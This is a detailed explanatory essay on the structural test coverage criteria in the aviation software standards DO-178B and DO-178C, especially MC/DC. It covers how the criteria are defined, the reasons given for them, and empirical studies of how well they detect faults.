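# Do the test coverage criteria of safety software standards rest on evidence? DO-178B, DO-178C and machine learning

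## What DO-178B and DO-178C ask of testing

DO-178C (*Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*) is the guidance regulators use to accept software on civil aircraft. It covers the whole development of a program, including testing. Developers have to test the software against its requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. The required coverage rises with the harm a failure could do, and the most dangerous software must meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

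Aviation needs a rule for how much testing is enough because testers cannot try every possible input. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that the statistical methods manufacturers use to control the quality of physical parts don't carry over to software. This is one reason the industry relies on coverage to decide when testing may stop. Engineers can show that their tests met a coverage criterion, but there is little public evidence that meeting it makes the software safer. Judging whether it does depends on exactly what the criteria measure.

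### An accepted route, not a law

RTCA, a US standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE jointly publish the guidance, which is called ED-12C in Europe. The first edition came out in 1982 and DO-178A followed in 1985. DO-178B, published in December 1992, was a complete rewrite that introduced the current software levels and MC/DC. A joint committee worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to keep it compatible with DO-178B unless there was good reason not to. *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case*, by the NASA researcher Holloway, describes the result as an update rather than a substantial revision. The coverage criteria changed little, so most of what people have learned about them under DO-178B also applies to DO-178C.

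Neither edition has the force of law. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes DO-178C in its advisory circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the regulations. A company that chooses this route must follow it in all applicable respects. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) takes much the same position. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company may propose another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and the agency approves it. Equivalence is harder to judge than it looks, because doing so requires some idea of how much safety the standard method delivers.

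The FAA still lets companies with established DO-178B processes use them for new software, provided the processes have no known deficiencies, have already produced certified software at the same level or higher, and meet a few other conditions. A company that does this may not declare that the software satisfies DO-178C.

### How software gets its level

The engineers who assess the safety of the aircraft's systems work out what would happen if each function failed. The severity of the consequences determines the software's level, and the level determines which of the guidance's objectives apply. The level does not set a failure rate that the software has to achieve.

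| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | Structural coverage required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety, or serious or fatal injuries among passengers | 69 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload | 62 | Statement |
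| D | Minor: inconvenience, or a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | None |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | None |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B. One is MC/DC. The other applies when the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, produces instructions that nobody can trace back to the source. Level A also requires someone other than the author to do the checking for 30 objectives, compared with 18 at Level B. So if the guidance makes Level A software safer than Level B software, MC/DC and the extra independent checking must account for most of the difference.

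The safety assessment lies outside DO-178C, which takes both the software level and the safety requirements as given. Holloway reconstructs the reasoning behind this division of labour. If the requirements include everything necessary for adequate safety, then software that meets them is safe enough, and the guidance need only address correctness. He concedes that this implication doesn't hold for software in general. It holds here only because other processes are supposed to have made the requirements complete, and testing against a requirement can't show that the requirement itself is wrong.

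### From requirements to tests to code

Engineers first write test cases from the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, and the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. Some tests give the software normal inputs, and others give it abnormal inputs to check whether it handles them. Software at Levels A to D must be tested against the high-level requirements, and software at Levels A to C must also be tested against the low-level ones. After running the tests and comparing the results with what the requirements call for, the team checks that every requirement has adequate tests.

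Structural coverage analysis comes only after that and determines how much of the code those same tests exercised. A tool commonly measures this by inserting probes into the source code to record what runs. The probes change the program, so engineers usually also run the tests on the original and compare the results.

If the analysis finds code that the tests never exercised, somebody has to explain why. There may have been too few tests for a requirement, in which case the team adds one. The code may implement necessary behaviour that no requirement mentions, in which case the team corrects the requirements and then tests against the corrected version. The code may be dead, meaning that it doesn't belong in the program and should be removed. Or it may be deactivated, meaning that the developers included it on purpose but this particular aircraft doesn't use it, in which case the team has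 to show that it cannot run by accident.

Explaining gaps in coverage is a large part of the purpose of measuring it, because a gap can reveal an unintended function that could do harm in flight. Tests derived from requirements are unlikely to reach such a function, since no requirement describes it.

People in the industry often speak of "MC/DC testing", a phrase that irritates specialists because coverage is a measure of the tests, not a way of testing. Holloway remarks that anyone who talks of having to do MC/DC testing is either speaking very loosely or does not know the subject, or perhaps both. When a branch of the code turns out to be untested, DO-178B gives no credit for a test written by reading the code to find a way down that branch. Official supporting material quoted by Hayhurst and colleagues gives two reasons. A test that starts from the code can never reveal a requirement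 that the programmer forgot to implement, and testers who work from the code come to treat whatever it outputs as the right answer. For the same reasons, code counts as "exercised", rather than merely "executed", only if someone has also compared its behaviour with the requirement behind it.

### The three criteria on one example

A *condition* is a single true-or-false term, such as "the left wheels are on the ground". A *decision* is the whole expression made by joining conditions with "and", "or" and "not". A condition standing alone is also a decision.

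*Statement coverage* means that every statement in the program has run at least once. *Decision coverage* means that every decision has come out both true and false, and that the tests have used every entry and exit point in the program. MC/DC includes decision coverage. It also requires that every condition has been both true and false, and that the tests have shown that each condition independently affects its decision's outcome.

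Spoilers are wing panels that reduce lift after landing. A program might be required to raise them if the crew has armed them (A) and either the left landing gear (B) or the right landing gear (C) senses weight. The decision is "A and (B or C)". Each test is written as three letters, so TTF means A is true, B is true and C is false.

One test is enough for statement coverage. With TTF, the decision is true, the spoilers go up, and every statement runs. A program that always raised the spoilers would also pass this test.

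Decision coverage needs a second test in which the decision comes out the other way, for instance FTF, where the crew has not armed the spoilers and they stay down. But in both tests the left gear senses weight and the right gear doesn't, so a program that checked only the arming switch would pass both.

MC/DC takes four tests:

| Test (A, B, C) | Outcome | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| TTF | True | Serves as the comparison for the next two tests |
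| FTF | False | With TTF, that A matters: only A changed, and the outcome changed |
| TFF | False | With TTF, that B matters |
| TFT | True | With TFF, that C matters |

Such a pair of tests is called an *independence pair*. A program that ignored any one of the three conditions would now fail at least one test.

These tests leave out four of the eight possible combinations, including TTT, the ordinary landing with both sets of wheels down. If the programmer had mistakenly used an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, all four tests would still pass, even though the spoilers would stay down on a normal landing. Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge that the minimum tests for an "or" cannot distinguish it from an exclusive "or". A test of the normal landing should already exist, since the requirements obviously call for one, but the coverage measure can be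 met without it.

A decision with n distinct conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to cover every combination. The difference hardly matters when n is three. With 36 conditions, however, covering every combination requires about 69 billion tests, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. MC/DC requires at least 37 tests, which would take less than half a second at the same rate.

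Boolean expressions (expressions that are either true or false) with many conditions are rare. Hayhurst and colleagues report on some 20,000 Boolean expressions in five pieces of Level A equipment from two aircraft models in 1995. About 81% had a single condition, and for those MC/DC requires nothing beyond decision coverage. Only 77 had more than ten conditions, and two had 36 or more. Even so, Hayhurst and Veerhusen, in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, cite a 1999 survey of the aviation software industry in which more than 75% of respondents found the MC/DC requirement difficult to meet and 74% described the cost as substantial or nearly prohibitive.

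### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

Each pair in the spoiler example changes one condition and keeps the other two fixed. This is *unique-cause* MC/DC, the version in DO-178B's glossary. It is attractive because nobody has to analyse the logic to see that a condition affects the outcome. If only that condition changed and the outcome changed too, the condition was the cause.

This approach fails when a condition appears twice in a decision. For example, "(A and B) or (A and C)" is logically the same as the spoiler decision, but DO-178B counts each appearance as a separate condition, so it has four conditions and only three inputs. To show the effect of the first A, a tester would have to change it while holding the second A fixed, which is impossible because they are the same variable.

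*Masking* MC/DC avoids the problem by allowing other conditions to change, provided that analysis of the logic shows they could not have influenced the outcome. In "A and (B or C)", TTF and FFT are an acceptable masking pair for A. All three values differ between the two tests, but "B or C" is true in both, so only A can have changed the result. Masking also gives the tester more pairs to choose from. In "(A or B) and (C or D)", it allows nine pairs for A, compared with three under unique-cause. The minimum number of tests usually stays the same.

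Regulators came to accept masking in stages. Members of the Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of software specialists from the regulators, agreed at a meeting in February 2001 that it should be acceptable. Chilenski (2001), in *An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage*, compared it with unique-cause and a hybrid of the two, and preferred masking because it was the simplest to achieve and seemed no worse at finding coding errors. The position paper that argued for masking cautioned against relying on the point about finding errors, because MC/DC is meant to judge whether the tests are adequate, not to detect errors, and because Chilenski's work had not yet been externally reviewed.

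Masking also explains how a coverage gap can expose a mistake that every test has missed. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a requirement for "A and (B xor C)", where "xor" is the exclusive "or". The programmer types B in place of A, so the code reads "B and (B xor C)". Four seemingly adequate tests all give the right answer. But B is false in two of them, and a false input to an "and" makes the output false whatever the other input is. The result of the "xor" therefore can't be seen in the output of those two tests, so they don't count towards its coverage, and no other test covers the "xor" with B false.

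To fill the gap, the engineer writes a test from the requirement, with A true, B false and C true. The required result is true but the program returns false, so the test exposes the error. If the engineer had written the test from the code instead, the expected result would have been false and the test would have passed.

### What toolmakers have to settle for themselves

Real projects measure coverage with software tools, but DO-178B's definitions aren't precise enough to program one from. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007), a report for the FAA, identified ten ambiguities that a toolmaker has to resolve. DO-178B's glossary has no entry for "statement", "Boolean expression" or "Boolean operator". In C, where an integer can stand in for true or false, a tool may have to work out from the context which expressions count as decisions.

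The longest-running argument has been about the word "decision". Many software engineers take it to mean a branch point, such as an "if". Under DO-178B's wording, an assignment such as "Z := A or B" also contains a decision, even though it doesn't branch. The Certification Authorities Software Team, a group of regulators' specialists, supported the literal reading in *What is a “Decision” in Application of Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2002), partly because a programmer could otherwise avoid the criterion by computing a complicated expression first and branching on the result later. The paper is not official policy. Rapita Systems, which sells coverage tools, reports a project where the branch-only reading gave about 18,500 decisions to cover and the literal reading added nearly 2,400.

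Another difficulty comes from languages that stop evaluating an expression once its result is settled. If A is false in "A and B", the program may never evaluate B. Supporting material for DO-178B suggests treating each condition in such an expression as a separate decision. For "(A and B) or C", this reduces the number of tests from four to three, and those three can miss a stray "not" in front of B. Santhanam and colleagues still recommended accepting the weaker reading, but noted in a footnote that they had not all agreed.

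DO-178C did not clear all this up. According to Kozyrev (2022), in *Structural Coverage Analysis of Entry and Exit Points*, the entry and exit points on which decision coverage partly depends still have no definition, so toolmakers supply their own. Newer programming languages bring new cases. In Rust, a programmer can compare a piece of data against a whole pattern in one step, and such a match can contain many conditions without a single "and" or "or". Zaeske, Albini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* that any pattern that can fail to match should count as a decision, although the literal definition does not cover it.

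Santhanam and colleagues wrote 165 small test programs and tried most of them on three coverage tools, two commercial products used in the aviation industry and one that Boeing had built for itself. All three tools made mistakes. The worrying mistakes are reports of coverage that the tests did not achieve, because they hide gaps that somebody should have explained. One tool did this 13 times, another did it 15 times, and the third did it in 19 of the 106 Level A programs it ran. Some of these failures were limitations that the vendors had documented. The researchers had also picked cases where they expected trouble, so the counts are a poor guide to how often the tools err in everyday use.

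## The reasons given for the coverage criteria

DO-178B specified which coverage criterion companies had to meet at each level but gave almost no reasons. The committee that revised it was supposed to write a rationale for every objective, under terms of reference that *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B* (Pothon, 2012) reproduces in full. The members meant to do this early, because agreed reasons would have helped them settle arguments about the new text, but they didn't finish in time. The rationale came out alongside DO-178C in DO-248C, a companion document that clarifies the guidance without adding to it.

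The official reasons for the criteria appeared 19 years after the criteria. They may still be right, but the people who wrote them were explaining an earlier committee's choice and had little cause to reopen it. According to Pothon, the revision started from the view that DO-178B already struck the right balance between effort and confidence, and that the new edition should improve it "without raising the bar". Under the committee's directives, any modification had to meet a documented need and bring a defined benefit, but the criteria already in the standard did not have to.

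### What DO-248C says

The rationale for Level C is that statement coverage was "deemed satisfactory". The rationale for Level B is that decision coverage "was considered sufficient to address the increase in the associated hazard ...". Holloway quotes both passages and finds little in them beyond the intuition that more dangerous software deserves more thorough coverage.

The passage quoted by Holloway does explain the choice of MC/DC. The committee wanted the tests of Level A software to explore every logical expression fully, but recognised that trying every combination was impractical, and chose MC/DC as a compromise. The method came from the testing of hardware logic. Three aircraft programmes had already applied it to software, concentrating on showing that each term in a Boolean expression could affect the result. The passage doesn't identify these programmes or give the number of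 errors the method caught in them.

The method for checking MC/DC by hand still reflects the criterion's hardware origins. Hayhurst and Veerhusen redraw the source code as a circuit of logic gates and borrow two ideas from circuit theory. *Controllability* is the ability to set a gate's inputs to the values a test needs. *Observability* is the ability to see the gate's result at the circuit's output. An "and" gate needs one test with every input true and, for each input, one test with only that input false. These tests show that every input is connected and works as it should.

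The same tests may not be enough for software. People who test finished circuits are mostly looking for manufacturing defects, such as an input stuck at one value, in a design they already trust. Software faults are mistakes in the design itself, such as a forgotten case or the wrong operator, and there is no general reason why tests suited to finding a stuck input should also be good at finding such mistakes.

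Anyone defending the coverage criteria is really making three separate claims, and they need different evidence:

- **Measuring coverage helps.** Evidence for this would show that engineers who investigate coverage gaps find errors or missing requirements that they would otherwise have missed.
- **The chosen criterion is the right one.** This calls for a comparison with other criteria that cost about as much to meet.
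- **Each level needs the criterion assigned to it.** This is the most demanding claim, because it depends on how much risk remains after a team has met each criterion, and on whether that much risk is tolerable given the harm a failure could do.

A person could reasonably accept that measuring coverage helps but doubt that MC/DC is the best measure, or accept MC/DC but wonder why Level B software is not required to meet it.

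### Why measure coverage at all

In 2012, Holloway made a first attempt to write out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. He identified four assumptions behind it: the software has to satisfy airworthiness requirements from outside the document; the requirements given to the software team are complete enough that correct software will be safe; developers may choose their own activities and methods if they meet the objectives; and standard software engineering practices work.

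The assumption about standard practices matters most for coverage. DO-248C explains only what is specific to aviation and refers readers to "the public literature" for everything else. Programmers in many industries use statement and decision coverage, so the case for these measures presumably depends on the findings in that literature.

Holloway then looked in the guidance for claims about coverage analysis and found three. The first is that checking the tests against the requirements confirms that the tests satisfy the guidance. The second is that structural coverage analysis confirms whether the tests covered the code to the extent the software level requires. The third is that this analysis also identifies unintended functions in the software. Only the third claim is about the software itself. The first two establish only that a project has followed the standard, which doesn't help to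 judge whether the standard is good.

*Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007) explains this claim with a picture of two overlapping areas, one for the requirements and one for what the program does. Checking the tests against the requirements will generally reveal an unimplemented function, which is a requirement without matching code. Structural coverage analysis will generally reveal an unspecified function, which is code without a matching requirement. This is a good argument for doing both, but it is weaker than Holloway's wording of the claim, because a requirements-based test may happen to run the unspecified code. The coverage tool then marks that code as exercised, and nobody has a reason to look at it.

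Chilenski, a Boeing engineer who helped devise MC/DC, gives another argument for looking at the code. He points out that testers working from requirements rely on rules of thumb and may picture the program differently from how the programmer built it. His example is a program that takes three lengths and reports whether they form a triangle and, if so, whether it is equilateral, isosceles or scalene (no two sides equal).

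One programmer might first check that the lengths form a triangle and then work out the type. Another might work out the type first and then check validity separately for each type. Suppose the testers include one invalid case, with sides of 1, 2 and 5. In the first program, this exercises the only validity check. In the second, it exercises only the check for scalene triangles. If the programmer got the isosceles check wrong, the program might accept sides of 2, 2 and 5, and no test would reveal the mistake. Coverage analysis would show that the code for rejecting invalid isosceles triangles had never run.

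Statement coverage is enough to expose the gap in this simple version, so the example supports measuring coverage but gives little support for MC/DC in particular. Chilenski analyses several versions of the program and finds two for which tests that achieve MC/DC of the requirements don't achieve MC/DC of the code.

In his experience, the most common cause of a coverage gap is a design or coding decision that nobody wrote down, and that should have become a low-level requirement with its own tests. He therefore thinks coverage is mainly useful for checking and improving the development process, and only secondarily for finding errors in the product.

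That view is the basis for the usual reply to critics who say that MC/DC finds few errors. Holloway calls test coverage one of the most frequently criticised parts of DO-178B and links the criticism of structural coverage to poor understanding of its purpose. He hoped that stating the claims carefully would show which criticisms were valid and which rested on misunderstandings, and he accepted that the valid ones would mark places where little confidence was justified.

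The reply works against someone who treats MC/DC as a way of testing, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. If coverage measures how thorough the tests are, tests with better coverage should find more faults, at least on average. If they don't, a high score is no reason to be reassured. Experiments on fault finding are therefore relevant even if nobody intended MC/DC as a method of finding faults.

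### Why MC/DC in particular

Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, say that MC/DC was developed to help meet a need for extensive testing of complex Boolean expressions in safety-critical applications. Their article appeared two years after DO-178B made MC/DC a requirement. Hayhurst and Veerhusen describe the aim as a degree of confidence comparable to that of exhaustive testing, with fewer tests, but only experiments can show how close MC/DC comes to this.

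Chilenski again gives the fullest argument for MC/DC, based on the purpose of each part of a program. Developers include a statement because they thought the system had to do something, a decision because they thought some situation needed special handling, and a condition because, in the right circumstances, it alone should determine the outcome of the decision. If the tests never show a condition doing this, nobody has demonstrated that it works, or even that it belongs in the program. In the spoiler example, a team that never saw the right landing gear change the outcome would have no evidence that the sensor was doing anything.

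This is a sensible reason to care about conditions. It is less relevant to programs whose difficulties lie in arithmetic or timing, and it adds nothing for the many decisions with only one condition.

Chilenski calls MC/DC a weak measure of whether tests have probed the boundaries between cases. Suppose a condition is "altitude is below 1,000 feet". Tests at 200 feet and 30,000 feet make it true and false, which is all MC/DC requires. If the programmer typed 10,000 by mistake, both tests would still pass. Chilenski developed an extension that requires test values close to such boundaries, but DO-178C doesn't mandate it.

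NASA argues in the handbook on its software requirements that anything less than MC/DC leaves a risk that some set of conditions behind a safety-critical decision has gone untested. But MC/DC leaves that risk too, since it left four of the eight combinations untested in the spoiler example. Taken at face value, the argument would require exhaustive testing. NASA, too, describes MC/DC as a compromise between rigour and effort.

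Decision coverage can ignore whole conditions, and exhaustive testing is out of reach for long expressions. These are reasonable grounds for a compromise, but they don't show that MC/DC is better than other possible criteria between the two. In 2001, Chilenski set out to supply data for a rational choice of coverage criterion for Level A software, more than eight years after DO-178B had set one. His comparison of the forms of MC/DC also included statement and decision coverage. DO-248C isn't an independent source of support. In *Appendix C of DOT/FAA/AR-01/18*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Holloway (2020) recalls that Chilenski's report was part of a NASA-led project and that some of the project's material went into the DO-248C discussion of the coverage criteria.

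### Three purposes and the problem of substitutes

DO-178B lets a company propose another way of meeting an objective if it can show that the new method satisfies the objective's intent. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, points out that the standard mostly doesn't state that intent. His example is MC/DC, which could serve at least three purposes.

The obvious purpose of the coverage criteria is to test the code thoroughly. A less obvious one is to force companies to write detailed requirements. The tests have to come from the requirements but also cover the branches of the code. This is only possible if the requirements have much the same branching structure as the code. If a requirement said only "raise the spoilers after landing", nothing in it would lead a tester to try the right landing gear on its own. The team would fall short of MC/DC and would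 have to write a better requirement. The third purpose is to make sure that there is no unreachable code, because code believed to be unreachable sometimes runs in circumstances that the requirements left out.

Suppose a company wants to replace MC/DC with a mathematical proof that its code meets its requirements. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) mentions research by the University of York and the defence company QinetiQ on when a proof could be at least as convincing as testing. The group that wrote DO-178C's supplement on formal methods considered the results. A proof might be better than even thorough testing at showing that code meets its requirements. But a company can prove that its code satisfies a vague requirement, and the proof may not reveal extra code that no requirement mentions.

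Whether a regulator should accept the proof therefore depends on what MC/DC was for. If the purpose was only thorough testing, rejecting the proof wastes money and perhaps forgoes some safety. If detailed requirements and the removal of unreachable code were part of the benefit, accepting the proof could take away some of what has made DO-178B work, as Rushby worries. Whether an alternative meets EASA's condition of ensuring an equivalent level of safety depends on the same question.

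The reasons given for structural coverage are a little better than Rushby's account suggests. An official clarification from 2000, quoted by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, lists three purposes for structural coverage analysis: to establish how thorough the requirements-based tests are, to help demonstrate that there are no unintended functions, and to provide evidence that the team verified the code structure to the degree its software level requires. The third is circular, since it justifies the requirement by pointing to the requirement. The first two roughly match Rushby's thorough testing and absence of unreachable code. The list omits detailed requirements, so a company could satisfy all three purposes and still lose that benefit. It also applies to structural coverage in general and doesn't explain what MC/DC adds to the weaker criteria.

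Rushby would like the standard to state the intent of each objective. He thinks a complete argument showing how the required evidence leads to explicit safety goals would be even better.

### Why each level has its own criterion

The reasons for requiring different criteria at different levels are the weakest. Chilenski's argument for MC/DC applies equally to Level B software, where programmers also include conditions because they are supposed to matter. The levels differ in how much effort it is worth spending to check those conditions. That is a good basis for having levels, but applying it requires knowing roughly how much safety each additional criterion adds.

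Under regulators' advisory material, a catastrophic failure condition should have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and a hazardous one about 10⁻⁷. These figures apply to aircraft functions and not to software, but the software levels follow the same scale of severity. The tolerable rate of failure falls by a factor of a hundred between Level B and Level A, and DO-178B requires somewhat more evidence that the software is correct. Rushby describes it as a conundrum why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure, and says that the question has received "scant attention".

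He does report one promising answer, which Bertolino and Strigini and, separately, Littlewood proposed. Call software *perfect* if it will never suffer a safety failure, however long it stays in service. Nobody can be sure that a particular program is perfect, but people can judge how likely it is. Since perfect software never fails, the probability of a failure is:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure, given that it is imperfect)

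If the extra work at Level A makes perfection more likely, the first factor falls, and so does the probability of failure, as long as the second factor doesn't rise. This explains how a standard concerned with correctness could reduce failures, but not by how much. Someone would still have to estimate how much MC/DC raises the probability of perfection at Level A, and how much it would raise it at Level B. The effect may also be limited, because Rushby defines perfection relative to what the requirements should have been and attributes most software errors to incorrect requirements, which coverage can't expose.

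Holloway and Graydon tried to reconstruct the whole argument behind DO-178C, level by level. They use *warrant* to mean the explanation of why a set of premises is enough to establish a conclusion. When neither DO-178C nor DO-248C explained why certain objectives were sufficient, they chose not to speculate and wrote a warrant that simply asserted that they were. They had to do this repeatedly. Statement coverage was one of the few objectives with any stated reason, so coverage is relatively well explained compared with the rest of the document.

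In their reconstruction, every difference between Levels A and B concerns confidence, including MC/DC. Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit* explains the reasoning, using statement coverage as an example. A program can be correct even if the tests missed some of its statements. Covering those statements doesn't make the program correct, but it gives people a better reason to believe that it is. The case for a separate criterion at each level therefore depends on how much confidence each criterion justifies. On that question, DO-248C describes the criteria for Levels B and C as "considered sufficient" and "deemed satisfactory".

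Holloway and Graydon could have proposed better warrants of their own, but they expected every reader to find something to dispute. They based this on the DO-178C committee's attempt to write its rationale. The members generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but they agreed very little about why, and even less about why objectives were assigned to particular levels. The committee kept the assignments without a shared explanation of them.

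### How much expert judgement is worth

Both the judgement of the committees and the experience of three aircraft programmes are evidence for the criteria. Rushby regards standards like DO-178B as a store of accumulated experience. In his account, the committee's debates amount to an unwritten safety argument for a whole class of systems. The committees include all the interested parties, their meetings are open to the public, and the industry investigates its accidents and incidents conscientiously and feeds the lessons into later guidance. The three aircraft programmes at least gave the committee some idea of what the method was like to use before it became compulsory.

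Disagreement about the reasons can even count in favour of the criteria. If one engineer values MC/DC because it forces people to write detailed requirements, and another because it exposes code that shouldn't be there, there is still a reason to require MC/DC if one of them turns out to be wrong. But people may also agree on a criterion because they bargained, or because they are reluctant to drop a rule that everyone has already spent money following. An outsider can't tell which without a record of the reasoning.

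The safety record of airline software also supports MC/DC, though it reflects the whole certification system and not MC/DC alone. Holloway considers the record strong evidence that DO-178B has been adequate so far. He also warns that it is hard to predict whether this success will continue if the reasons for it are unknown.

Engineers' experience is better evidence for some of the claims than for others. Engineers who trace a coverage gap to a missing requirement can see that measuring coverage helped. They learn much less about whether MC/DC is better than the alternatives, because they seldom build the same system twice with different criteria. They also cannot learn from working on Level B software which failures MC/DC would have prevented, because Level B does not require it.

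## Whether MC/DC tests find faults that other tests miss

The most direct way to learn what MC/DC adds is to test a program against its requirements, then write the extra tests that MC/DC requires and see what faults they find. Aircraft manufacturers could do this with their own software, but they rarely publish the details of their testing. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, Dupuy and Leveson (2000) collected data from tests of a satellite's software. They noted that critics in the industry had called MC/DC expensive and ineffective without offering any data.

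### The HETE-2 satellite

HETE-2 was a small scientific satellite that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was building for NASA. Its attitude control software kept it pointing in the right direction, and a software failure could have led to the loss of the satellite. The software had about 6,000 lines of C and ten operating modes, with complicated rules for switching between them. The researchers thought its requirements and safety problems were similar enough to those of aircraft software for the results to be relevant.

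Functional tests, written from the specification, came first. They checked whether the software changed mode at the right time, whether its readings matched the satellite's physical state, and whether each mode worked correctly. They found several errors, including a threshold that a programmer had entered as 1.7453 when it should have been a thousand times smaller.

The researchers then used coverage tools to see what these tests had missed. Most of the gaps were in code for handling errors. No test had simulated a broken magnetometer, an impossible voltage reading or a fault on the bus that connects the sensors to the computer, so the code for dealing with them had never run. The team removed some of the unexercised code, which turned out to be dead, and wrote new tests for the rest. The software passed most of the new tests, but the gaps and the new tests exposed several errors.

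One important error involved the solar paddles, the panels that unfold in orbit. The software originally recorded their position as 0 for stowed and 1 for deployed. Programmers later gave each of the four paddles its own bit, so the value with all four deployed became 15, but parts of the code still checked for 1. As a result, the software kept using the satellite's inertia figures for stowed paddles after the paddles had deployed. The functional tests hadn't revealed this because the figures for stowed and deployed paddles were so similar. Another error involving the same variable blocked a mode change that wasn't in the specification, so no functional test had covered it.

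The program also crashed in the new tests when it received an incorrect magnetometer value, because it used a pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) that the code had never set. The handling of bus errors had a design mistake. If one sun sensor reported an error, the software discarded the readings from all of them, which made sense for a brief interruption but not for a sensor that had failed permanently.

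In their abstract, Dupuy and Leveson report that the extra tests detected important errors that functional testing could not, and that MC/DC found errors that a weaker criterion, condition/decision coverage, could not. That criterion requires every condition and every decision to come out both true and false, but doesn't require each condition to affect its decision independently. But the one problem they describe in the body of the paper as needing MC/DC would have done no damage if left in the software. Decision coverage could also have found the important paddles fault. They attribute this to chance, because the expression involved happened to contain an "or", and with an "and" instead, decision coverage could have missed the fault.

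Statement coverage should have been enough to reveal much of this, because the tests never ran the line for deployed paddles in the code that chooses the inertia figures, or the branches for bus errors. The study is therefore good evidence that measuring coverage helps, but it does little to show that MC/DC is the right measure.

The study also lacks a comparison with other uses of the same time. Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of all testing time. A tester who spent that time simulating broken sensors might have found the pointer error without any coverage tool.

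Going from decision coverage to MC/DC took little extra work, because only 11% of the decisions had more than one condition. Decision coverage alone would presumably have taken most of the 40%. The decisions were simple partly because the programmers had written nested "if" statements where others might have joined conditions with "and" or "or". Dupuy and Leveson warn that this style is prone to errors, and the functional tests had found an error in one of the nested "if" statements.

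### Counting the possible mistakes

Other researchers have studied single Boolean expressions, which are small enough that every possible error can be counted. Chilenski and Miller published a formula in 1994 for the probability that a set of tests detects an error in such an expression.

Take the spoiler decision, "A and (B or C)". Its three conditions have eight combinations, and an expression can be true or false for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. Four tests settle the result for four of the combinations and leave the other four open. That means 2⁴ = 16 functions pass all four tests, namely the correct one and 15 wrong ones. If the programmer is equally likely to have written any of the 256, the chance that an error gets through is 15/256, and the formula gives a detection probability of about 94%. For N conditions and M different tests, it is:

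P(detection) = 1 − (2^(2ᴺ − M) − 1) / 2^(2ᴺ)

Each extra test roughly halves the chance of missing an error. For expressions with many conditions, the formula gives about a 75% chance of detecting an error with two tests, the minimum for decision coverage, and about 50% with one test, the minimum for statement coverage. MC/DC gets a much higher figure than either only because it requires more tests. The formula doesn't account for how the tests were chosen, so any four different tests of the spoiler decision would get the same 94%. Chilenski acknowledged this when he used the same model in 2001, and said it was unknown whether tests chosen by the MC/DC rules would do significantly better on real errors than the same number chosen at random.

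It is also unrealistic to assume that every wrong function is equally likely. A programmer who gets an expression wrong will usually get it nearly right, and a near miss agrees with the correct expression on most inputs. Chilenski therefore also tried MC/DC on mutants, which are copies with one small fault put in on purpose. For expressions with up to four conditions, he checked every mutant against every minimal set of tests that achieved MC/DC. He had time for only some of the expressions with five. The results for unique-cause MC/DC were:

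| Conditions | Tests | Detection predicted by the formula | Mutants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 94.1% | 94.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 6 | 98.4% | 92.0% |

The formula does well for two and three conditions, but for more than three it predicts an improvement that doesn't happen. With five conditions, the tests missed about five times as many faults as the formula predicts. Chilenski blamed the mismatch on mutation, which produces only some of the possible wrong functions. But programmers don't produce all of them either, so the mismatch may be a reason to distrust the formula.

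He would have needed real faults to settle the matter, but he had no airborne software with documented faults. He also did not run random tests on the mutants, so the question about random tests remained unanswered.

Kandl and Kirner (2010), in *Error Detection Rate of MC/DC for a Case Study*, got worse results with software from the car industry. They seeded faults in a program and ran tests that achieved as much MC/DC as the code allowed. The tests missed 22% of the wrong variable names and 8% of the wrong operators. They also pointed out that an MC/DC test set has no chance of detecting some faults, however high its average detection rate.

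### What MC/DC is sure to catch

Kapoor and Bowen (2004) used Boolean logic in *A formal analysis of MCDC and RCDC test criteria* to work out when tests will detect each of six kinds of fault. The simplest guarantees of detection follow from the definition of MC/DC, at least when each condition appears only once in a decision and the tests use unique-cause pairs.

If the programmer has written "not B" where the requirement specifies "B", the code will give the wrong result in both tests of the independence pair for B. If the programmer has added a condition that doesn't belong, the code's result will change between two tests that should give the same result, so one of them must fail. MC/DC tests also catch an "or" written in place of an "and". MC/DC for "A or B" includes a test in which only A is true, and that test fails because the code returns true when it should return false.

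MC/DC offers no such guarantee for a condition that the programmer forgot, because tools can measure coverage only of code that exists. If the programmer overlooks the right landing gear and writes "A and B" for the spoilers, the tests TTF, FTF and TFF achieve MC/DC on that code, and the code passes all three. Testing reveals the mistake only if somebody has written a test for the right landing gear from the requirements.

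Experiments with mutants can hide this weakness. Researchers often choose tests that achieve MC/DC on the correct program and then run them on the faulty one, so the tests exercise conditions that the faulty version may lack. On a real project, the tool measures coverage on the code the programmer wrote, including any faults.

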